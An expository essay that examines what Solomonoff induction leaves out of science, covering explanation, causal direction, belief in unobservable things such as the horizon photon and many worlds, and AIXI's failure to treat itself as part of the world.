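A theory can predict a result and still leave us wondering why it happened. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that science exists mainly to answer such questions. He writes, "Prediction – even perfect, universal prediction – is simply no substitute for explanation." He imagines an oracle that can give the outcome of any experiment we describe. Given the design of a spaceship and the plan of a test flight, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off. But it could not have designed the ship or given us a way to prevent the explosion. To work that out, we would have to understand how the ship works.

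Solomonoff induction is weaker than the oracle because it only predicts the next observations and can't be asked for other predictions. So if the oracle falls short of science, Solomonoff induction does too.

The oracle would be more useful than Deutsch suggests, though. An engineer with unlimited time could submit every possible design and keep the ones that reach orbit. Real engineers can't do this, because there are about 10^30 designs that take 100 bits to write down, and checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years. Real engineers therefore need to understand rockets to know which designs are worth submitting. An ideal reasoner that can run every program could also check every design, so on this point the argument shows only that limited reasoners need explanations.

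The oracle could also help us find the fault. If the ship has 1,000 parts, we could learn by asking 1,000 questions whether replacing any single part prevents the explosion. If only replacing the fuel seal does, the ship exploded because of the seal. We could then ask about thicker seals or warmer weather, and each answer would explain a little more.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar argument about radio. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism implied that waves existed which nobody had yet detected. According to the essay, a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly but would never have found radio. "Never" seems too strong, because if the system's forecasts came from something like Maxwell's equations, it would also predict that a spark in one circuit can cause a spark in a separate loop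 of wire across the room, which is how Heinrich Hertz detected the waves in the 1880s. But somebody would have had to think of asking the system about the loop.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Anyone who wants more than prediction has to say what makes an explanation good. Deutsch says a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the same facts. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) retells Deutsch's example of the seasons. In Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Demeter is sad. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god and still account for winter every year, or make her sad twice a year if winter came twice. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. The angle of the tilt is adjustable, but most of the rest follows from geometry, so the two hemispheres can't both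 have summer in July.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2021 that "hard to vary" is very close to the usual standard of simplicity. Counting bits mostly supports him. Suppose the myth works equally well with any of 1,000 gods. Naming one takes about 10 bits, so the version with Demeter has about a thousandth of the weight of a program that makes the same forecasts without naming anyone. The mixture can therefore assign a high probability to winter coming while giving very little weight to Demeter (if a program can make claims about Demeter at all). Adjusting the myth to fit two winters a year also takes extra bits, which lower its weight just as they did for the fitted theories in the previous section.

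Elton distinguishes internal variability, which is how much a theory can change without changing its predictions, from external variability, which is how much it must change to fit new data. One could measure external variability by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into the new one. Elton thinks this differs from Occam's razor because the size of the original model doesn't matter. A million-bit model of the Earth's weather that needs only 20 more bits to work on Mars would do well on Elton's measure, although its program is very long.

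The difference is smaller than it looks in Solomonoff induction, because once observations on Earth have offset the million bits, only the additional 20 bits count against the model when data arrive from Mars. Elton also admits that any explanation can be turned into any other unless we first restrict the permitted variations. Deutsch's standard therefore depends on which variations we permit, much as program length depends on which universal machine we choose.

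The bound on extra loss contradicts the claim by some of Deutsch's admirers that a predictor will keep going wrong if it ignores explanations. This argument assumes that some program could reproduce the forecasts of the whole scientific community, including those that scientists reach through explanations.

### A program as opaque as the world

Ngo still thinks the oracle argument works against Solomonoff induction. He accepts that a purely predictive theory can be valuable, since Newton's law of gravity was a great advance even though Newton did not explain why gravity obeys it. But people could understand Newton's law and build on it. The program with the most weight in the mixture might just simulate our world, and could then be as hard to understand as the world itself.

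The commenter Vaniver replied that we should look at families of programs instead of single programs. Each program might combine some laws of motion with a particular starting state. Suppose two sets of laws, A and B, begin with equal weight, and the observations have ruled out 99% of the starting states for A and 99.99% for B. A then has 1% of its weight left and B has 0.01%, so A is 100 times as probable. This resembles the way scientists compare theories, since the laws are the theory and the starting states are details that nobody knows exactly.

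Ngo had three objections. First, someone has to decide which programs belong together, which is hard and may be impossible. No program can tell, for every pair of programs, whether both always give the same output. Second, even the right family of programs might teach us little about the world. General relativity might be somewhere in a huge program that calculates quantum states, but finding it there could be harder than discovering it by studying nature. Third, there is no general way to get a sensible, limited answer to a limited question. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a question about Canada invading the United States could become a question about seeing a headline, but "why do animals age?" can't be translated in this way.

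Vaniver agreed with these objections, but suggested that we need models because our computing power is limited. A computer that could run every program would have no reason to sort them into models, because the sum over all of them already expresses its uncertainty. A reasoner that saves work by storing intermediate results and grouping similar cases will treat those results and groups as objects that need explaining. The LessWrong commenter TAG answered that people can value an understanding of reality for its own sake. Deutsch's example of a magic trick supports TAG's point, since someone who can predict how the trick will end usually still wants to know how the magician does it.

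### What would happen if

When we ask for an explanation, we largely want an answer to a what-if question. Ngo cites research by Miller showing that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that might have happened instead, and that they find causes more helpful than statistics. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm. Someone who knows only this correlation can forecast storms but can't tell that pushing the needle down wouldn't cause one.

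A predictor can learn the difference if its programs receive actions as inputs along with past observations, as they do in Hutter's AIXI. Suppose storms follow 90% of low barometer readings but occur on only 20% of days overall. One program treats a reading made low by pushing the needle like a real one and gives a storm a probability of 90%. Another ignores the reading when the needle has been pushed and gives 20%. If pushing the needle has no effect on the weather, the first program loses about 2 bits more per push on average. After ten pushes, the second program's weight relative to the first has typically grown by a factor of nearly a million.

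But someone has to push the needle, because Solomonoff induction doesn't choose actions. The bound on extra loss covers only the actions that somebody actually takes, and two programs that make the same predictions about all of these can make different predictions about every other action. Experience with other dials may help, if some program has learned that moving a pointer rarely changes what the dial measures.

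Some what-if questions concern changes nobody can make, such as what the solar system would look like if Jupiter were twice as close. A student who knows Newton's laws can change one number and work out the answer. A program that predicts raw sensory data may contain the same number, but we would have to find it among all the code that turns planets into points of light and then into bits.

The preference for short programs helps a little here. A short program would probably store Jupiter's distance once and use it to calculate the planet's brightness, the length of its year and its pull on Saturn, so changing that number would change all three. A program that listed Jupiter's past positions would be longer and would contain no such number. Prediction can therefore favor programs that contain answers to what-if questions, even about impossible actions, but the formula for the mixture does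 not extract those answers.

### Which of two things is the cause

Often we can't intervene and have to infer causes from observation alone. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) proposed using program length to do this. They treat information shared by two things as a sign of a causal connection. Suppose two essays take at least 5,000 bits each to describe, but only 7,000 bits together. They share 3,000 bits, so one writer probably copied from the other or both copied from a third. Stock phrases hardly affect the result, because they take few bits to describe.

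This shows that there is a connection but not which way it runs. To find the direction, Janzing and Schölkopf consider a quantity with two settings and another that varies continuously. Suppose, for example, that someone flips a coin each day to decide whether to turn on a heater. The room's temperature follows a bell curve on days when the heater is off, and the same curve shifted upwards on days when it is on. Over all days, the temperatures form two humps. We can explain the two humps if the heater affects the temperature, but not if the temperature affects the heater.

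We can count the bits by assuming that each number in the description takes 10:

| Assumed direction | Describing the cause | Describing how the effect depends on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater → temperature | A fair coin: 0 bits | Midpoint, size of the shift and width of the curve: 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Temperature → heater | Two humps, with the same three numbers: 30 bits | Midpoint, and how steeply the chance that the heater is on rises with temperature: 20 bits | 50 bits |

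In general, the rule says that if X causes Y, then

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)),

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes each distribution, and the inequality holds up to a constant. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, use this version.

However, the second row of the table counts some information twice. The midpoint appears in both parts, and we can calculate the steepness from the shift and the width. If the second part may reuse numbers from the first, both directions take 30 bits. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) gives the general result that the two totals are equal up to a constant when each description can build on the other. To infer a direction, we have to describe the parts separately and assume that they share no information in the correct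 direction.

*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) expresses this assumption by saying that the cause and the mechanism are "independently chosen by nature". *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses solar panels as an example. More efficient cells change how much power a given amount of sunlight produces, but they don't change the sunlight. The assumption can fail, for instance, if an engineer designs the panels to suit the local climate, because the mechanism then contains information about the cause. The method also assumes that exactly one of the two things causes the other and that nothing hidden affects both. Even when these assumptions hold, some relationships look equally simple in both directions, such as a straight-line relationship between two quantities that follow bell curves.

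Practical methods can only approximate K. Tran and colleagues use neural networks and measure how well a network fits the data and how much information it takes to describe the network. Their method did better than related ones on most of the artificial and real data sets they tested. But *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) warns that such methods use the rule about K only as "a philosophical foundation", so they aren't guaranteed to find the right causal direction.

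The rule doesn't follow from Solomonoff induction, though both use the same measure of length. The mixture weights whole programs, and a program can reuse any number it contains. Programs that generate the heater data in either order therefore have about the same length and make the same forecasts. The mixture could still learn something like the rule if its data included many pairs of quantities that people had first observed and then manipulated. Programs that used an approximate version of the rule would gain weight if it predicted the effects of the manipulations.

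### A bonus for the best explanation

Another proposal is to give the best explanation some extra probability when we update our beliefs. This breaks Bayes' rule, which Solomonoff induction uses throughout. People do seem to reason this way. In an experiment by the philosophers Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach, people watched someone draw ten balls from one of two urns whose contents they knew. Their ratings of how well each urn explained the draws helped predict their beliefs about which urn it was, even after accounting for the correct probabilities.

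Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, used simulations to ask whether this is a mistake. The simulated reasoner watches tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is one of eleven values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, all equally probable at the start. After each toss, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

(P(H) × P(toss | H) + bonus) / (the sum of the same expression over all eleven hypotheses).

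The bonus is 0.05 for the hypothesis closest to the observed frequency of heads and zero for the rest. If every bonus were zero, the result would be Bayes' rule.

Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each value and recorded when the true hypothesis first passed a probability of 0.9. With the bonus, this most often happened around the 100th toss, and with Bayes' rule usually well after that. For a coin that always lands heads, it took 14 tosses with the bonus and 23 without. Measured by squared error, the bonus made beliefs slightly less accurate on average for most coins, but the differences were not statistically significant.

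Early on, the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis. After ten tosses of a fair coin, this happens about 75% of the time. As stated, the rule can even revive a hypothesis that the data have refuted. After one tail and 20 heads, the frequency of heads is 0.952, which is closer to 1 than to 0.9, so the rule gives the bonus to "always heads" despite the tail.

Douven argues that extra speed can be worth some loss of accuracy. In a second simulation, 200 doctors each treat 100 patients, whose chance of dying rises with time. Each doctor receives test results one at a time and treats the patient as soon as one of eleven possible conditions passes a probability of 0.9. The right treatment lowers the chance of death and the wrong one raises it. A quarter of the doctors use Bayes' rule, a quarter use the bonus just described, and the rest use two other explanatory rules. After each round, the half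 of the doctors whose patients survived most often stay on, and a copy of each replaces the others.

Douven ran this simulation 100 times, for 100 rounds each. The doctors who used Bayes' rule always died out. The simple bonus usually won, after its average size had fallen to about 0.01. Its users had an average survival rate of 87.3% in the final round, compared with 87.1% and 87.2% for users of the other two explanatory rules. When Douven changed how the risk of death rose with time, one of those two rules did best instead, but Bayes' rule didn't win in any of the variations he tried. He concludes that Bayes' rule is not the best rule in every situation, though he doesn't claim that any explanatory rule is.

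The fixed threshold of 0.9 matters a great deal here. In one of Douven's examples, the right treatment halves a patient's chance of death, p, and the wrong one raises it to (1 + p)/2. If an untreated patient has a 50% chance of dying, the right treatment makes it 25% and the wrong one 75%. A doctor who is 70% sure of the condition can reduce the risk to (0.7 × 25%) + (0.3 × 75%) = 40% by treating at once, but the threshold makes the doctor wait. The bonus pushes a hypothesis past the threshold sooner, so it may save lives by making doctors act earlier, without improving their beliefs. If doctors who used Bayes' rule could choose when to act by comparing expected survival rates, no rule could beat them on average, because their starting probabilities match the way the simulation assigns conditions.

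Even if the bonus improved forecasts in some setting, this would not show that Solomonoff induction lacks something. A short program can apply Douven's rule to a coin and forecast the next toss, so the mixture already includes that program and the bound on extra loss applies. The simulations are better evidence against telling people to combine Bayes' rule with a fixed threshold for action. We also learn little from them about explanation as Deutsch understands it, because the "best explanation" of the tosses is just the hypothesis closest to the observed frequency.

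### New concepts, instruments and a sense of what matters

Leon Lang, who wrote the technical introduction mentioned earlier, asked in a 2025 post in *Leon Lang's Shortform* what more anyone could want from a theory than Solomonoff induction offers. He said that the theory is precise, predicts well and describes how science works. A commenter, TAG, replied that it only predicts. Another, Kaarel, wrote a long answer about what the theory leaves out of science.

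Kaarel compares a scientific theory to a theory in logic, which gives us things to talk about and questions to ask about them. Classical mechanics gives us objects with masses and positions, and relates these to forces. The theory helps a lot with textbook physics problems, but very little with predicting the brightness of one pixel on a laptop screen. Even the textbook problems require skills that the theory doesn't state. Besides the new concepts and objects of study described in the first section, Kaarel's list includes new instruments, new mathematics such as the derivative, new methods for finding causes in economic data, several ways to think about the same thing, and a sense of what is worth understanding. Kaarel allows that some of this may appear "inexplicitly inside the inductor".

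Concepts that improve forecasts can appear in a program. One that predicts the orbits of planets may well work with rates of change, even if nothing in it corresponds to the word "derivative". But predicting how people use a word is different from understanding it. Suppose a teacher labels pictures as "dog" or "not dog" and gets 3% of them wrong, mostly by calling wolves dogs. A program that has the right concept and treats the errors as random loses about 0.19 bits per picture. If describing the teacher's mistakes exactly takes 500 extra bits, a program that includes them outweighs it in the mixture after about 2,600 pictures. The mixture then predicts that the teacher will call the next wolf a dog. That forecast is correct, but a child who understood the word would say that the teacher was wrong.

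In a related forum discussion, one participant suggested penalizing code more heavily than errors, so that the program with the simple concept would win. Another pointed out that a short program can avoid the heavier penalty by containing a universal mixture that uses the ordinary one. The first participant hoped the idea might still work if programs had to judge each picture separately instead of predicting one long sequence.

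New instruments and a sense of what is worth understanding are harder to get from prediction. A forecaster doesn't build telescopes, although it could predict what someone would see through one if its inputs included actions. Log loss also treats all bits alike. A pattern in a webcam's noise that saves one bit per frame saves about 5.2 million bits a day at sixty frames a second, while a theory of a disease might save one bit per patient. An ideal predictor has enough computing power to learn both from the data it receives, but experiments are still limited, so someone must decide whether to study the webcam or the disease. Choosing the experiment that most improves the forecasts could easily favor the webcam. AIXI chooses actions for the rewards it expects, so it could favor the disease, but only if whoever sets the rewards already cares about the patients.

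## Believing in things that can never be observed

A search for explanations usually leads to new observations sooner or later, but some beliefs never do. Suppose someone points a torch at one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the light will eventually cross our cosmological horizon, the distance beyond which nothing it does can affect anything on Earth. Most people who accept the physics also believe that the light keeps going. They accept a general rule that a thing does not stop existing just because nobody can observe it any longer.

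Yudkowsky defended this rule in a 2008 essay, *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, using the example of a single photon, or particle of light. Like the stars in Andromeda, the photon adds nothing to the length of a theory's code, but a law that made photons vanish at the horizon would lengthen it. He first concluded that it is simpler for the photon to go on existing, then decided that this was not quite right, because we have no separate belief about the photon. We believe certain laws because they have passed many tests, and those laws imply that the photon continues to exist. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing for no reason that the photon had hit a speck of dust on its way would be belief in the "additional invisible", which he advises against.

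The rule could affect a real decision. Yudkowsky imagines a ship that will cross the horizon before its passengers can found a colony. Launching it for their sake makes sense only if they go on existing after it crosses.

He also says that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. One reader replied that people accept this law because of what they have observed, so if energy did disappear somewhere, the law would be wrong. All the evidence for it comes from our side of the horizon. "Energy is conserved everywhere" and "energy is conserved up to the horizon" fit that evidence equally well, much as "green" and "grue" do, except that these two versions of the law never predict different observations. We have to choose the version without the exception before the laws imply that the photon survives.

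### Two programs with the same output

Solomonoff induction can learn the rule for things that are hidden only for a while. Suppose one program is almost sure that a ball which rolls behind a sofa is still there, while another gives it only an even chance of turning up. Each ball that turns up roughly halves the second program's weight relative to the first, so after 20 balls its relative weight has fallen by a factor of about a million. A photon beyond the horizon never turns up, so it can't provide this evidence.

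Suppose a program called the keeper simulates physics and prints what an observer on Earth will see. Another program, the deleter, does the same but has 20 extra bits of code that erase whatever crosses the horizon. Both print the same bits forever. The keeper starts with 2^20 (about a million) times the deleter's weight. Each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds between them stay the same whatever anyone observes.

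These odds have no effect on the forecasts. If the deleter's starting weight is w, the two programs together contribute

(2^20 + 1) × w × p(x)

to the mixture, where p(x) is the probability that both give to the observations. Swapping their weights would leave this sum unchanged. The mixture therefore predicts exactly the same things whether the odds favor the keeper or the deleter.

Another universal machine could reverse the odds. It might erase by default whatever can no longer affect the output, and need 20 bits of code to turn this off. Here no data will ever make the two machines' odds agree. If the colony ship carries ten million people, the expected number of survivors beyond the horizon is almost exactly ten million on the first machine and about ten on the second.

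The keeper and the deleter agree about what people on Earth will see but disagree about what the ship's passengers will see. They are therefore not one theory in different words, as two equivalent sets of equations for mechanics may be. A commenter on *The Strong Occam's Razor*, a 2010 LessWrong post by cousin_it, drew a similar distinction between theories that agree on all known observations and theories that provably agree in every possible situation.

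The post offers a thought experiment. Someone could seal a person in a box, to be tortured for 50 years, and throw the box beyond the horizon. Under a rival theory of physics, the victim vanishes as soon as the box closes, and all observations are exactly the same. Anyone who would still refuse to do this apparently finds the rival theory less credible. The author admits that the argument slides from what we ought to do to what is true, but it does show that people don't treat the two theories as equivalent.

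### What the weights measure

Whether "a million to one" tells us anything about the photon depends on an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that a good theory describes what exists, including things nobody can observe, while instrumentalists regard a theory only as a tool for predicting observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between Occam's razor as a rule about what to believe and as a rule of method. An instrumentalist can use Solomonoff's formula as it stands, but a realist needs a reason to treat the weights as probabilities that the world is a certain way.

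The LessWrong commenter TAG argues that Solomonoff induction supplies no such reason, because programs contain no statements about what exists. Physics students who learn F = ma are also told that F is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. The equation for electrical power, P = IV, has the same form, so the form alone doesn't determine what either equation is about. A programmer may name a variable MASS, but the output would be the same under any other name.

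Some programming languages calculate a value only when the output requires it. In such a language, the keeper would never calculate the photon's position beyond the horizon, even though its code has no instruction to delete anything. The photon is therefore still there if we go by the code, but not if we go by what the computer does.

TAG also doubts that the weights are probabilities of anything. They add up to at most 1, but so do the areas of the slices of a one-square-metre cake. A program can also predict successfully without corresponding to reality, since completely different programs can produce the same output. TAG argues that once we have discarded the programs that predict badly, preferring the shortest of the rest does not improve prediction. This is right about the keeper and the deleter but wrong about green and grue, which agree so far but will differ later.

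Vaniver answered that the weights obey the rules of probability and express our uncertainty before we have any data. If we group programs into families, as Vaniver suggested for explanations, the total weight of the programs that carry out roughly the same function is the probability that this function underlies reality. Our observations come from reality, so programs that predict them badly drop out, and those that remain would probably be deeply similar. On this view, we find the truth entirely through the data, and the preference for short programs, which keeps the total weight finite, is "basically an accounting convenience".

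These replies work well for forecasts, and TAG agrees that the arrival of the next bit is an event with a probability in the ordinary sense. But they don't help with the photon. If we group programs by their output, the keeper and the deleter are in the same group, and adding their weights removes the difference between them. If we group programs by their inner workings instead, the two are in different groups, but then the odds between them come entirely from the preference that Vaniver calls a convenience. Vaniver accepts something close to this for a god who never intervenes. When two programs give the same observations and only one of them simulates such a god, we can't learn anything about which is right by investigating.

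Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) offers a proof that Occam's razor is correct, in the sense that the simplest theory consistent with the observations is the most likely to predict correctly. This doesn't decide between the keeper and the deleter, because they predict equally well.

TAG does accept one version of the razor, which treats a theory as a list of claims. Adding a claim can't make the list more probable, so "the laws of physics hold, and Odin created them" is at most as probable as "the laws of physics hold". This is a reason to leave out gods that make no difference to predictions, but it can't decide between the keeper and the deleter, because neither theory's list contains the other's. The first theory claims that the laws hold on both sides of the horizon, and the second that they hold only on ours. This razor favors only the weaker theory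 that the laws hold on our side, which leaves open what happens to the photon.

### Many worlds

The same question arises in quantum mechanics, where physicists describe a particle by a wave function that can combine several possible results of a measurement. Schrödinger's equation determines how the wave function changes, yet an observer sees only one result. Collapse theories add a process that removes the other possibilities. The many-worlds interpretation adds no such process, so every result occurs in some branch of the world, and the branches soon stop affecting one another. Some collapse theories make slightly different predictions from many-worlds, which experiments could test, but the dispute about Solomonoff induction concerns the versions that predict the same observations.

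Physicists and philosophers have used Occam's razor to argue both for and against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) quotes Anton Zeilinger, who asks why anyone should "invent so many worlds" when other interpretations don't require them. It also quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who thinks the razor favors many worlds over theories with hidden variables.

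Yudkowsky took the second side in *Decoherence is Simple*, another essay from 2008. He compares the other branches to a spaceship beyond the horizon. The laws we have tested imply both, and removing either would take an extra law. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) similarly argues that someone who cuts off the branches for simplicity's sake could also claim that space ends just outside the solar system, and that vibrations at the boundary produce what looks like light from distant stars.

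In 2012 a LessWrong commenter objected that this counts only part of the code. In Solomonoff induction, a program has to predict one observer's data from the first bit, so a program that simulates every branch must also pick out the observer's branch. If picking out the right data took no code, the best theory of everything would be a very short program that prints every possible string, since its output would include our data. But specifying where to find a given 1,000-bit record among all the records of that length takes 1,000 bits, so the full program is no shorter than the record itself.

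The commenter gjm replied that collapse theories require just as many bits. Suppose an observer makes 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely results. Specifying the results takes 1,000 bits, either in code or in log loss, whether we regard them as the observer's branch or as the random outcomes of 1,000 collapses.

| What the program needs | Many worlds | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger's equation | Same | Same |
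| The 1,000 results | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| A way to turn the wave function into an observer's data | Needed | Needed |
| A rule for following one branch with the right probabilities | Needed | Comes with the collapse rule |
| A rule for removing the other branches | None | Needed |

Which program is shorter depends on the last two rows. Defenders of many worlds say that a collapse program has to do everything a many-worlds program does and then delete something. One of them added that the collapse program would have to look ahead to find out when a branch can no longer affect the observer. TAG replied that a single-world theory need not mention observers. gjm conceded that keeping track of a branch might take as much code as collapsing the wave function.

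Yudkowsky is right that the number of worlds is no more of an objection than the number of stars. But whether Solomonoff induction favors many worlds depends on the lengths of two programs that nobody in the dispute has written. Even if the many-worlds program were 20 bits shorter, its advantage would be like the keeper's, in that no observation could change it and choosing another machine could reverse it. Vaniver noticed that the answer may differ for a prior that penalises long computations.

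TAG thinks many people on LessWrong are inconsistent, because they say beliefs should affect what we expect to experience but also care which of two interpretations with the same predictions is true. TAG says that if they can have non-empirical reasons to believe in branches that never affect us, theists can have such reasons to believe in gods that never affect us. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the branches follow from equations that physicists already use, while the gods are an additional claim. But as with the photon, the branches follow only if the equations hold without exception.

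### What a state is like from the inside

Mitchell Porter's objection goes further than TAG's. In *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, a 2012 LessWrong post, he grants that comparing programs is a good way to choose between mathematical models of physics. But he argues that the method can find only a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving from one to another. It can show that state X probably came from Y, and Y from Z, but not what it is like to be in any of those states.

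One of Porter's examples is pain. A program that predicts someone's behavior might contain a number that rises when her hand touches a hot stove and causes the hand to pull back. The program gains weight because it predicts well, but nothing in the code shows that the number stands for something that hurts. Porter says that people would have to tell an AI which state is pain. Even then, he thinks, an AI without consciousness would not really know that being in that state means feeling pain.

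The photon made a difference of 20 bits, but a program for someone who feels pain could be identical to a program for someone who only behaves as if they do. No choice of machine would then produce odds between the two. Unlike the photon, which nobody can observe, pain is something the person who has it is directly aware of. But Solomonoff induction represents her observations as a string of bits, which can record that two sensations differ but not what either is like, so what Porter cares about is missing before prediction begins.

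A reader called this a category error, like thinking our knowledge of circuit design is incomplete because it can't account for classes, the units that make up Java programs. A full description of a computer's circuits determines what a Java program will do, even if it never mentions classes. If experience depends on physical states in the same way, a program that gets the states right has left nothing out. Porter thinks current physics leaves experience out altogether. His suggestion that a mind may be a mass of entangled electrons somewhere in the brain is very speculative, but his objection doesn't depend on it. Log loss can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same behavior.

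### What realists and instrumentalists should conclude

To an instrumentalist, Solomonoff induction doesn't need an added rule that things continue to exist beyond the horizon. The rule makes no difference to any forecast, so it is at most a convenient way of writing programs, since a program that keeps the photon needs no code to delete it.

For a realist, the rule is a claim about the world, and Solomonoff induction supports it only if someone chooses a machine on which deletion takes extra code and also decides to read programs as descriptions of what exists. Neither choice is part of the definition, and no data can favour either one. Solomonoff induction therefore lacks the realist's rule, although it learns the version about balls behind sofas. Yudkowsky wants the realist version. In *The Fabric of Real Things* he says it is true, though untestable, that a spaceship doesn't blink out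 of existence at the horizon. He also says the claim that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003 is meaningful but false.

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller accepts Solomonoff's probabilities but denies that there is a fundamental external world. On his view, a person at any moment is just a pattern of information, and Solomonoff's formula gives the chances of what she will experience next. He proves that her experiences may come to look as if she lived in a world with simple laws. For a world whose probabilities take K bits to describe, the chance of this is at least 2^(−K), so simpler worlds are more likely. In *Realism about the external world*, Müller debates this view with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist who, like TAG, asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. Müller answers that physicists also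 disagree about what the probabilities in quantum mechanics mean, but can still use them to make predictions. He counts only claims that hold on every universal machine, which would exclude the keeper's million-to-one advantage.

The colony ship is a harder case for instrumentalists. They can forecast everything that people on Earth will ever see of it without settling whether the launch does anyone any good. Cousin_it came to favor dropping talk of truth and acting as if every program's world were real, counting each in proportion to its program's weight. This favors launching the ship if the weights come from the first machine, but the passengers hardly count if the weights come from the machine that deletes by default. An instrumentalist might instead care about what anyone will observe, including the colonists. But Solomonoff induction forecasts only the bits it receives, and a predictor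 on Earth will never receive anything the colonists see after they cross the horizon.

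## Treating oneself as part of the world

People are part of the world they study. Their eyes and brains obey the same laws as rocks, and a falling rock can damage their eyes or stop them from thinking. Most scientists therefore accept the rule that a reasoner should regard itself as a physical object like any other. The definition of Solomonoff induction doesn't include this rule. It contains a string of bits and a sum over programs, but no machine that receives the bits or computes the sum. It assumes that bits keep arriving, that the record of past bits stays intact and that nothing interferes with the calculation.

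The programs can't fully supply the missing machine either. Suppose a lamp lights whenever the predictor gives the next bit a better than even chance of being 1. To predict the lamp, a program would have to work out the predictor's forecast, which no program can always do because the forecasts are uncomputable. The programs can simulate brains, ordinary computers and rough approximations of the predictor, but not the predictor itself.

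### The anvil

Rob Bensinger, who wrote a series of LessWrong posts on the subject, called the fault Solomonoff Cartesianism, after Descartes' view that mind and body are different kinds of thing. His main example was AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that this would be a fault even in a computer powerful enough to run the formula.

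Bensinger imagines a robot that runs AIXI and gets rewards for scientific discoveries. As an experiment, it lets an anvil fall on its own head. One program in its mixture predicts that bits will keep arriving after the anvil lands. Another is the same but has 20 extra bits of code that make it stop printing when the anvil lands. Both fit everything seen so far, so the first has about a million times the weight of the second. Experience can't correct this, because every observation the robot has made was followed by another. If the second program is right, no further bit arrives to raise its weight.

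Solomonoff induction alone can't drop an anvil on itself, because it doesn't choose actions. Log loss scores only forecasts of bits that arrive, so it never penalizes a forecaster for being certain that another bit will always come. Following this part of the rule therefore doesn't improve the forecaster's score.

### What damage can teach

Several people replied that AIXI could learn nearly everything else about its own body. An anonymous specialist, one of three whose comments Bensinger posted, saw no real distinction between the data ending and the robot seeing black forever with a fixed reward. If that is right, the robot only has to learn when to expect black.

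A robot running AIXI could easily learn that its cameras go black when crushed. Suppose it has ten cameras, and accidents crush three of them, which then send only black frames. A program with the general rule that crushed cameras go black correctly predicts millions of bits per frame that a program without the rule gets wrong, so it soon has nearly all the weight in the mixture. An exception for the last camera would take extra code, so the mixture forecasts black from all seven remaining cameras if an anvil crushes them together. If the robot's reward sensor has also read zero whenever it was damaged, and its rewards are normally positive, AIXI will avoid the anvil.

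A LessWrong commenter, itaibn0, applied the same reasoning to the computer. Suppose AIXI runs on machines in several cities, which share their data. Each time someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city, and it could infer that the same would happen with the last machine. Another commenter, cromulented, doubted that an agent could learn about death by watching someone destroy its twin, because its own data would not stop and the sight would be an input like any other. In reply, matheist imagined several agents that can read one another's inputs. If someone drops an anvil on one, the others receive garbage from it. Their own data continue, but the garbage gives them reason to expect the same if an anvil hits them.

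The reply fails if the damage is to the part of the robot that makes choices. Suppose the robot gets 1 unit of reward today for installing a faulty chip. Tomorrow it will choose between a box worth 10 and an empty one. If it has installed the chip, it will choose at random. Installing the chip is therefore worth 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and refusing is worth 10. But AIXI plans as if all its later choices will be the best available, so it values installing the chip at 1 + 10 = 11 and installs it.

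If the fault were in the robot's arm, so that AIXI chose one box and the arm grabbed another, AIXI could learn this from a few trials, because its programs predict what follows each choice. They never predict the choices themselves, so AIXI would learn nothing about its next choice even from a hundred bad ones. Solomonoff induction can learn to predict choices if someone else's robot is making them and the data include them. After ten random choices, it would give the eleventh roughly even odds. AIXI's failure to predict its own choices therefore comes from how it uses its predictor.

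Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one. Another commenter, Cyan, pointed out that children also need protection until they learn what is dangerous. No learner can discover by trial and error that a mistake is fatal, so it has to generalise from seeing other things damaged. The mixture can do that, as long as predicting "black forever" is an acceptable substitute for predicting "nothing more".

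### Death or a missing forecast

The unnormalised version of Solomonoff induction does allow for the data to end. Some of its programs stop printing, like the silent programs that lowered the probability of the law about ravens, so at each step the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to less than 100%. Suppose that, among the programs that fit the data, those that print a 1 next have 60% of the weight, those that print a 0 have 30%, and those that print nothing more have 10%.

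In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 10% as the agent's probability of dying. They show that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose another interpretation, that the silent programs have failed to make a forecast, so the probability of a 1 could be anything from 60% to 70%. Normalising ignores the silent programs and gives 60/90, or about 67%.

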